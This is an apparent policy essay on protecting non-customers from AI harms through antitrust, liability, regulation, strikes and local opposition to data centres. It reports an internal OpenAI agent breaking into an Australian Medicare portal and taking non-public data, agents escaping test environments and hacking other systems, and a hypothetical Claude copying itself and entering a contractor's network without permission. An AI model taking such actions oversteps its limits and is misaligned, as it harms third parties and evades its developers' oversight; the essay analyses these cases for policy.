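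The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. Justice John Paul Stevens called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but wrote that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not protect the public by granting manufacturers monopoly privileges.

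The ruling does not forbid all cooperation on safety. Stevens acknowledged that ethical rules could be lawful if they regulated and promoted competition, and courts often accept common technical standards. If AI developers told one another how their agents had escaped from test environments, competition between them would barely decrease. A shared test for biological weapons risks would carry somewhat more legal risk because it could delay a release, but developers could still compete on price and quality.

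An agreement not to train a more capable model before a certain date would be much harder to defend, since capability is the main thing developers compete on. A court might still review it case by case, because judges usually treat agreements as automatically illegal only when they know that kind of agreement well. But the developers would then need to show that the agreement benefits competition. They couldn't do that by arguing that the public is safer if they compete less, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

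### The call for a slowdown and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down together and strengthen their safety measures. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the US government should mediate or at least enable such talks and would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

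Altman was less worried about the law, and said two days after the essay that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against the makers of all four products in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, which excludes people who use the free versions and people who use none of the products. They are asking for a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement, and treble damages (three times what subscribers lost).

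They argue that rivalry makes a subscription more valuable over time, so an agreement to improve more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $2 a month less than it would otherwise be. Each subscriber would lose $12 over six months, and treble damages would be $36 per subscriber, or $360 million for ten million subscribers.

Stan describes a complaint built from executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite the July open letter, whose signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent.

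An agreement made in public can be illegal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing minimum ticket prices, and each could see that the others had received it. The Supreme Court held that knowingly joining such a plan was enough to establish a conspiracy, even if the distributors had never spoken to one another.

But the distributors had specific terms to accept, while a company that says AI progress should be slower has not committed to delaying anything. The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could be stronger evidence for the plaintiffs, but only if the companies discussed how fast to develop AI and not, say, how to test for dangerous behaviour. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint also has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough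 alone.

The plaintiffs would then have to prove that the agreement harmed them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after the essay. It paused some training two days after the plaintiffs sued, but its own agents' behaviour gave it a reason to do so without any agreement.

None of the companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment on the suit, so the nearest thing to a public defence is Altman's earlier statement that the work could begin without an exemption. No ruling had become public by early December 2026.

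### Why subscribers and outsiders want different things

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a company slows down by itself, and they accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

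Rowley has a point about who should decide, but in the race models companies have too little reason to slow down alone. Suppose instead that the two sellers in the earlier price example agreed to offer only the safe version at 12. Each buyer would pay 2 more than the unsafe version's competitive price of 10, and an outsider would avoid a loss of 30. Each buyer could sue over the extra 2 and ask for three times that amount, or 6. The sellers probably could not defend the agreement by showing that it spared the outsider a loss of 30.

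The same example also shows why courts distrust these agreements. Once the two sellers have agreed on which version to offer, they might also agree to charge 20. Buyers would then lose 10 per sale, of which 8 would be profit for the sellers, and the outsider would be no safer than at a price of 12. Sellers who wanted the higher price would have an incentive to justify it by citing safety, and a judge would find it hard to tell how much of the increase safety required.

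In *Buist*, therefore, the interests of customers conflict unusually directly with those of outsiders. If the plaintiffs win, subscribers get money and faster improvements, while people who would have been safer under a slowdown lose that protection and have no claim of their own. They could submit a brief, but the judge could not simply weigh their losses against the subscribers' gains. The consumer welfare standard also leaves out the losses of outsiders who would prefer faster progress, such as patients waiting for AI-designed medicines.

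### Exemptions and their critics

Congress could settle the matter by exempting some safety agreements from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill before the September dispute. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued.

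A narrow antitrust exemption would have a precedent. A 2015 cybersecurity law let competitors share information about hacking threats and defences without breaking antitrust law, but it did not protect price-fixing or dividing up markets. A similar exemption for AI could cover sharing reports of dangerous behaviour and methods of testing for it. It would not cover agreements to slow AI development unless Congress included them.

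The proposal has opponents in both parties. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, but Amodei had called for a narrow one.

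Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, objects to self-regulation itself. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling such efforts by big technology companies "a proven failure". She wants Congress to help regulate AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" that would serve the companies, and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

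Past cases partly support these critics. In 1980 makers of steel electrical pipe, who said competing plastic pipe was a fire hazard, recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law. A loosely written safety exemption might also have protected the American carmakers' smog-control agreement. Antitrust law can block an agreement that would help outsiders, but it is also one of the few laws that can break up an agreement to withhold safeguards from them.

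That is a strong argument against a broad exemption, but a weaker one if Congress limits the exemption to named subjects and requires a government official to attend the talks. Congress could also pass safety rules that bind every developer, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another, and the Supreme Court has long allowed rivals to lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition.

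### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

Agency guidance would be quicker than a new law. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Its summary, published in November, quotes seven answers from unnamed experts, which is a small set of opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

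Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that existing law would be adequate with some help from the agencies. One recommended that the agencies issue letters and opinions, as long as they did so promptly, and warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation would be enough under current law. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep people safe.

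The experts disagreed about whether a judge or an agency may weigh safety at all. One was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied, in effect, that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars weighing safety against a loss of competition under that rule. This expert also feared that if safety could excuse one restraint, agencies would soon be asked to excuse others for whatever social goal was in fashion.

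If the second expert is right, guidance can help with shared tests and incident reports but not with a plain agreement to slow down, since an agency cannot change what the Sherman Act means. It also matters for *Buist* that a business review letter covers only the department's own enforcement plans. Subscribers could still sue for treble damages, so cautious company lawyers might advise against the agreement.

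### How European law counts people outside the market

European Union law is somewhat more favorable to such agreements. Article 101 of the main EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring economic or technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains.

In 2000, the European Commission applied this exemption to an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. The agreement removed some cheap machines from sale, but buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less power-station pollution. The Commission estimated the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

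Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are stricter about who has to benefit. Benefits to society count only if buyers are among those who receive them and the buyers' own share makes up for what the agreement costs them. In the price example, the agreement costs each buyer 2 and prevents a loss of 30. If buyers make up a tenth of the people who would have suffered that loss, they get back 3 and the agreement could pass. If they make up a twentieth, they get back 1.5 and it fails, although the total benefit is the same.

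The Dutch competition authority reached a similar result in 2015, when supermarkets and poultry producers planned to sell only chicken raised under better conditions. It found that shoppers valued the improvements at 82 cents per kilogram, while the plan would cost them €1.46. The authority counted the chickens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it.

An AI slowdown might have a better chance of passing this test than better chicken did, because hundreds of millions of people use the products and would share in any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. Developers would still have to show how large that reduction was and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it. An agreement to block fake sexual images would probably also pass, because it would cost subscribers little. But if a safeguard were expensive for subscribers and almost all of its benefit went to people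 who had never used the product, European law would give developers little more room to agree on it than American law does.

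## Lawsuits, regulation and outside inspection as protection for outsiders

The subscribers in *Buist* can sue because they paid for something. Other kinds of law protect people whether or not they are customers, and two incidents in 2026 tested that protection. In one, people used a chatbot to make sexual images of strangers. In the other, an AI agent broke into a government health portal.

### The Grok images

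In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress a real person in a photo by typing a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the victims as women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, whose ordinary pictures were online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

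xAI's rivals had stricter rules. OpenAI and Google both banned sexual images of real people without their consent, and one lawsuit accuses xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails". But the rivals' rules gave the people in the photos little protection. As with lenient garages, customers who want the harmful version go to whichever firm will supply it. In the earlier accident example, four careful firms at least kept the total risk down, but here a single careless one can serve everyone the others turn away. The stricter rules probably stopped only people who wouldn't bother to switch.

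xAI had advertised a "spicy mode", which two American states allege it built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Internal documents reportedly put its safety team at two or three people for most of that year.

xAI responded faster to governments than to rivals. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine for X of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. xAI promised tighter limits in January, but in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months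 After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found sexualised deepfakes on Grok's platform.

Formal enforcement has been slow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The European Commission was still investigating in early December 2026, almost a year after the scandal began. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the existing one.

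Victims brought some of the cases. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI had meanwhile sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, while plaintiffs in other suits were arguing that xAI itself was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Who is held responsible matters for prevention because a court can pursue users only one at a time, usually after the image has spread, while the developer can block the same request from all of them.

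Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in November (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states accuse the companies of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Many of the people in the sexualized images were not consumers of Grok, but a state attorney general can bring such a case without waiting for a victim who has the money and courage to sue.

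### The Medicare breach

The Australian incident involved an agent that OpenAI used internally and had not sold to anyone, and that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

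Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. |
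| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email in a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to pass the report up. Competition could not have shortened OpenAI's two delays, because customers had lost nothing and did not know about the breach, so they had no reason to leave.

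The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a review within days. Its *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing reporting duties, offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Sam Altman did not attend, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

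On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator after OpenAI's Medicare breach. He said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents rapidly. The rules would cover every frontier developer that wanted to operate in Australia, so none could gain an advantage by reporting incidents more slowly than its rivals.

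None of this is law yet. The government plans to legislate in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty to report. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach was illegal. The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

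### How liability makes a firm pay for harm to strangers

Liability means that a court can order a firm to compensate the people it hurts, even if they have no contract with it. A pedestrian can sue a careless driver she has never met, and a woman depicted in a fake image can sue the developer of the AI that made it if the law recognises her injury.

In the earlier price example, the safe version cost 12 to make, and the unsafe version cost 10 and did 30 of harm to an outsider. If every injured outsider could recover the 30 from the seller, the unsafe version would cost the seller 40. Both firms would then sell the safe version, and so would a monopolist, even if no buyer cared about outsiders or knew which version was which.

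Liability works less well when few victims win in court. A seller saves 2 per sale by choosing the unsafe version, so it will choose that version unless it expects to pay more than 2 per sale in damages. If one victim in ten wins, the expected payment is 3 and the safe version is still cheaper. If only one in twenty wins, the expected payment is 1.5. A firm selling the unsafe version can then undercut its rival, and competition brings the unsafe version back.

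In most accident cases the victim also has to prove negligence, meaning that the firm took less care than it reasonably should have. Firms often answer that they were as careful as the rest of their industry. That defence would be a serious problem for outsiders if all developers had equally weak filters, but it doesn't always succeed. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

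### Harms that a lawsuit does not reach

To win a lawsuit, a victim has to show whose product hurt her. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on several other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the remaining services all say they stayed within the user's instructions. The contractor, which bought none of these products, can't tell whom to sue.

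Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. An agent could sign a contract or spend the company's money only with a digital certificate that could be traced to the owners. They think the law would have to require this, since too few people would adopt it voluntarily. The certificate would help less with a break-in, because an intruder doesn't present one, so investigators would also have to trace the computers that ran the agent.

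Courts have occasionally dealt with victims who couldn't tell which of several rivals had sold the product that harmed them. In the 1970s, American women developed cancer because their mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with them. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. This rule suits DES, because the pills were practically identical, better than it suits image generators with different filters. Several other states have rejected it even for drugs.

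Lawsuits also do little about harm that is spread thinly. If AI-assisted fraud raised bank charges by $3 a year for 100 million people, the total loss would be $300 million a year, but no individual would lose enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action can combine small claims, though the group still has to prove that a particular developer caused the increase. A designer who loses commissions to an image generator usually has no claim, because the law doesn't treat losing work to a cheaper competitor as an injury. People who lose influence as employers and governments come to need them less usually have no claim either.

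Lawsuits protect outsiders least when a disaster would cause more damage than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compensation may also come too late if the disaster kills the people who would have claimed it.

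### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed three changes, including strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The victim would no longer have to prove what a reasonable safety test looks like, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. She would still have to prove whose AI caused the harm.

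Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a model beforehand and charge a careless developer more.

Because no insurer could cover the largest disasters, Weil also proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an accident does $1 million of damage, and accidents of that kind have a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. A court could add $100 million to the compensation, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. The Medicare breach might qualify. It did little direct harm, so ordinary compensation would be small, but it showed that an agent could break into a government system without its developer noticing for weeks.

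Compulsory insurance has a precedent in American nuclear power, where each operator must insure its reactors. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This gives each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the operators founded a joint institute that inspects their plants. A similar pool among AI developers would give each of them a stake in the others' safety. But the nuclear law also limits the industry's total liability to about $16 billion, which leaves the public exposed to losses above that amount.

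Harm that all rivals cause at once is particularly hard to insure. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because they seldom burn down on the same day. If five developers' models had the same weakness and attackers found it, all five developers would make claims together. A careful insurer would refuse to cover them or charge a great deal.

A leading objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm they do to strangers without being paid for the good. Suppose a research model is worth 20 to the company that buys it, gives patients 80 of benefit through new medicines, and does 30 of expected harm to other people. Society gains 70 from the sale, before the cost of making the model. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would not sell the model, because the buyer would pay at most 20.

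This objection is serious for AI used in medical research, and one answer is to subsidise the benefits instead of excusing the harm. The objection is much weaker for a tool that undresses people in photographs, which has no comparable benefit to strangers. Strict liability may also be unfair to a developer that made its model reasonably safe when a user deliberately misuses it. A legislature could limit strict liability to severe dangers and keep negligence as the test for everything else.

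### What a regulator can do that a buyer cannot

A regulator can demand a developer's internal records, test its model and stop the sale to everyone, including customers who like the product as it is, while a dissatisfied buyer can refuse it only for herself. A regulator can also act before anyone gets hurt. It needs evidence of danger to do so, but not an injured person who can prove which company caused her loss.

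Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The rules bind every company that offers such a model in the EU, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its rivals are just as bad.

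Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can open a case on its own initiative, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model are customers of the model's developer, and the Act gives them an explicit right to complain to the Commission about that developer. A woman shown in a fake image can complain to a national authority about a banned nudification tool, but she doesn't have the same formal route to the Commission.

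On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The case may depend on an exemption for research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes some lawyers' argument that the AI Act does not cover testing before a model goes on sale. If they are right, the law would not cover incidents like the Medicare breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. A research exemption makes sense when an experiment can hurt only the laboratory that runs it, but much less sense when the software under test can reach other people's computers.

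### California's and New York's laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Anyone may report an incident to the state, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

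New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates a state office to oversee them, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Grok images would not meet that standard, however many people appeared in them. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't either, and because it injured nobody, OpenAI might not have had to report it as a critical incident. These laws are meant to reveal dangers that could kill many people, and they may do that well, but they give little help to someone with a smaller injury, who cannot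 sue under either law.

Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also replace them with a stricter or weaker national rule.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei had written in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed national legislation to restrain it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the danger depends on each one's safeguards and on whether it is willing, or required, to hold a model back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through the plan's five principles:

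- developers would have to assess their models' risks;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the developers;
- evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside each company;
- a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without a break, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one;
- the government could block training that it judged too risky.

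Amodei does not want a general pause. His plan would address several weaknesses of lawsuits. The government could act before an accident, and the evaluators could tell it what was happening inside a company. Australian officials, by contrast, learned what had happened inside OpenAI only when the company chose to write to them. The rules would also bind all American rivals at once, but they would not bind a developer in China unless its government agreed to something similar.

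David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees, often by keeping newcomers out. Suppose a rule required audits and evaluators that cost every developer $50 million a year. That would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $100 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

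Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California does by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The waiting period is harder to judge because it would prevent the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead, but would also slow down a challenger about to overtake it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and wants rules that change the companies' incentives. He objects instead to Anthropic's chief executive deciding how the industry is governed, because Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a good reason for Congress to write the thresholds itself and to hear from people who don't work for developers, though companies' political spending makes that harder. It isn't a reason to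 reject outside testing, because a rule can protect outsiders even if the company that suggested it also profits.

Capture could also happen gradually through the inspectors. In response to Australia's plans, the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models and investigate accidents. Many of those people probably work for the developers, and a regulator that can't match the industry's salaries may have to rely on inspectors who hope to work for those developers later.

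## Votes, work, land and ownership as sources of influence

People who buy nothing from AI developers can still have leverage, meaning the power to withhold something that a firm or government needs. They can refuse to work, refuse a building permit or vote a politician out. Inspectors who hope for a job in the AI industry are more likely to be strict if their government fears the public. Some proposals would also make non-customers part-owners of AI companies. Much of this leverage has worked recently, but it might not if AI did most of the work that people do now.

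### What screenwriters won by striking

Hollywood's writers sell scripts to film and television studios, which are potential customers for AI that writes. In 2023 their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike for 148 days, according to DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023). The resulting contract let studios use AI but limited how they could use it against writers. According to Rutgers University's summary, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell her if it gives her AI-generated material. It also can't use that material to reduce her credit, such as by treating an AI-written draft as the work of an earlier author. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

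*Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reports that the next contract took less than a month to negotiate. It keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one about training. According to the WGA, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay them anything. The union made much larger gains on health care, with the companies agreeing to contribute an extra $280 million over four years.

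The studios negotiate as a group, so the contract binds them all and none can undercut the others by treating writers worse. But the contract can't require a studio to commission a script. The WGA reports that a shrinking industry has reduced the number of writing jobs, though it doesn't blame AI. The contract also doesn't protect people without a union or a regular employer, such as a designer who loses commissions to an image generator.

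A strike could stop giving writers much leverage long before AI replaced all of them. Suppose a strike costs a studio $10 million a week in lost programmes, and meeting the union's demands would cost $150 million. A strike of 21 weeks, about as long as the one in 2023, would cost $210 million, so the studio would do better to accept the demands at once. If AI allowed the studio to make three-quarters of its programmes without the writers, the same strike would cost only about $53 million, and the studio could wait for the writers to give up. The union will have to defend its AI protections with its remaining leverage when the current contract expires on 1 May 2030.

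### How communities stopped data centres

AI developers also need land, water, electricity and permits for their data centres, and a town can refuse some of these even if nobody there uses AI. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports that these made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

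A delayed project may still go ahead, so cancellations are better evidence of what opponents can achieve. Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that Relae, a climate services company, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion. According to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five.

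These numbers warrant some caution. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined an earlier Data Center Watch report and found that permit procedures or changes in regulation caused many of the delays. In several cases, a company withdrew one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also describes the overall number of new projects under construction as still rising fast, despite the cancellations.

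Opposition has also changed who pays for electricity. A utility may build power lines and substations for a large data centre it expects to serve. If the data centre uses less power than planned, the utility may recover the cost from other customers, including households. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that one Ohio utility told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

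Ohio's utility regulator has since required large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data centre that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would pay for 85. Without the rule, it might pay for 40 and leave other customers to cover much of the rest. Critics say this protection still has gaps.

Developers themselves have made some concessions. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes new terms from OpenAI under which the developer pays for grid upgrades and makes no secret deals with local officials. OpenAI itself met that standard only in July, when it cancelled a confidentiality agreement with a county in Georgia.

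### Where the blocked projects went

At least some projects moved to places where local people had less power to refuse them. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against advancing a data centre on city land. A month later the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a data centre on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The project may still affect the city's residents.

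Kump also points to West Virginia, where a 2025 state law exempts certified data centres from city and county rules on matters such as zoning and noise. Other projects go to places that want the money, such as Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a campus worth more than $50 billion. Nearly a quarter of the parish's residents live in poverty, and many people there welcome the investment, so moving a project doesn't always mean imposing it on somebody. These individual cases don't show what share of blocked projects moved.

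Competition can both strengthen and weaken a town's leverage over AI developers. A developer racing its rivals loses more from a year's delay, so it should be willing to offer a town more for permission to build. But towns compete with one another for jobs and tax revenue. If one asks the developer to pay for a new substation and a quieter cooling system, another can offer a site without those conditions. A statewide minimum standard would prevent this, just as a safety rule for every developer stops a careless firm from undercutting the others.

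Land would be a better source of leverage than work if AI replaced most workers, because AI would still need land for data centres and a great deal of electricity, and might need much more of both than it does now. But a town's leverage is strongest before a data centre is built and largely disappears once it is running. That leverage also comes from planning law, which a state can rewrite, as West Virginia did. And the planning process gives neighbours a say over noise, water and power bills, but hardly any over what the AI does to people elsewhere.

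### How AI money fared in the 2026 elections

The industry tried to influence the politicians who write such laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a group that can spend unlimited money on an American election but may not coordinate with a candidate.

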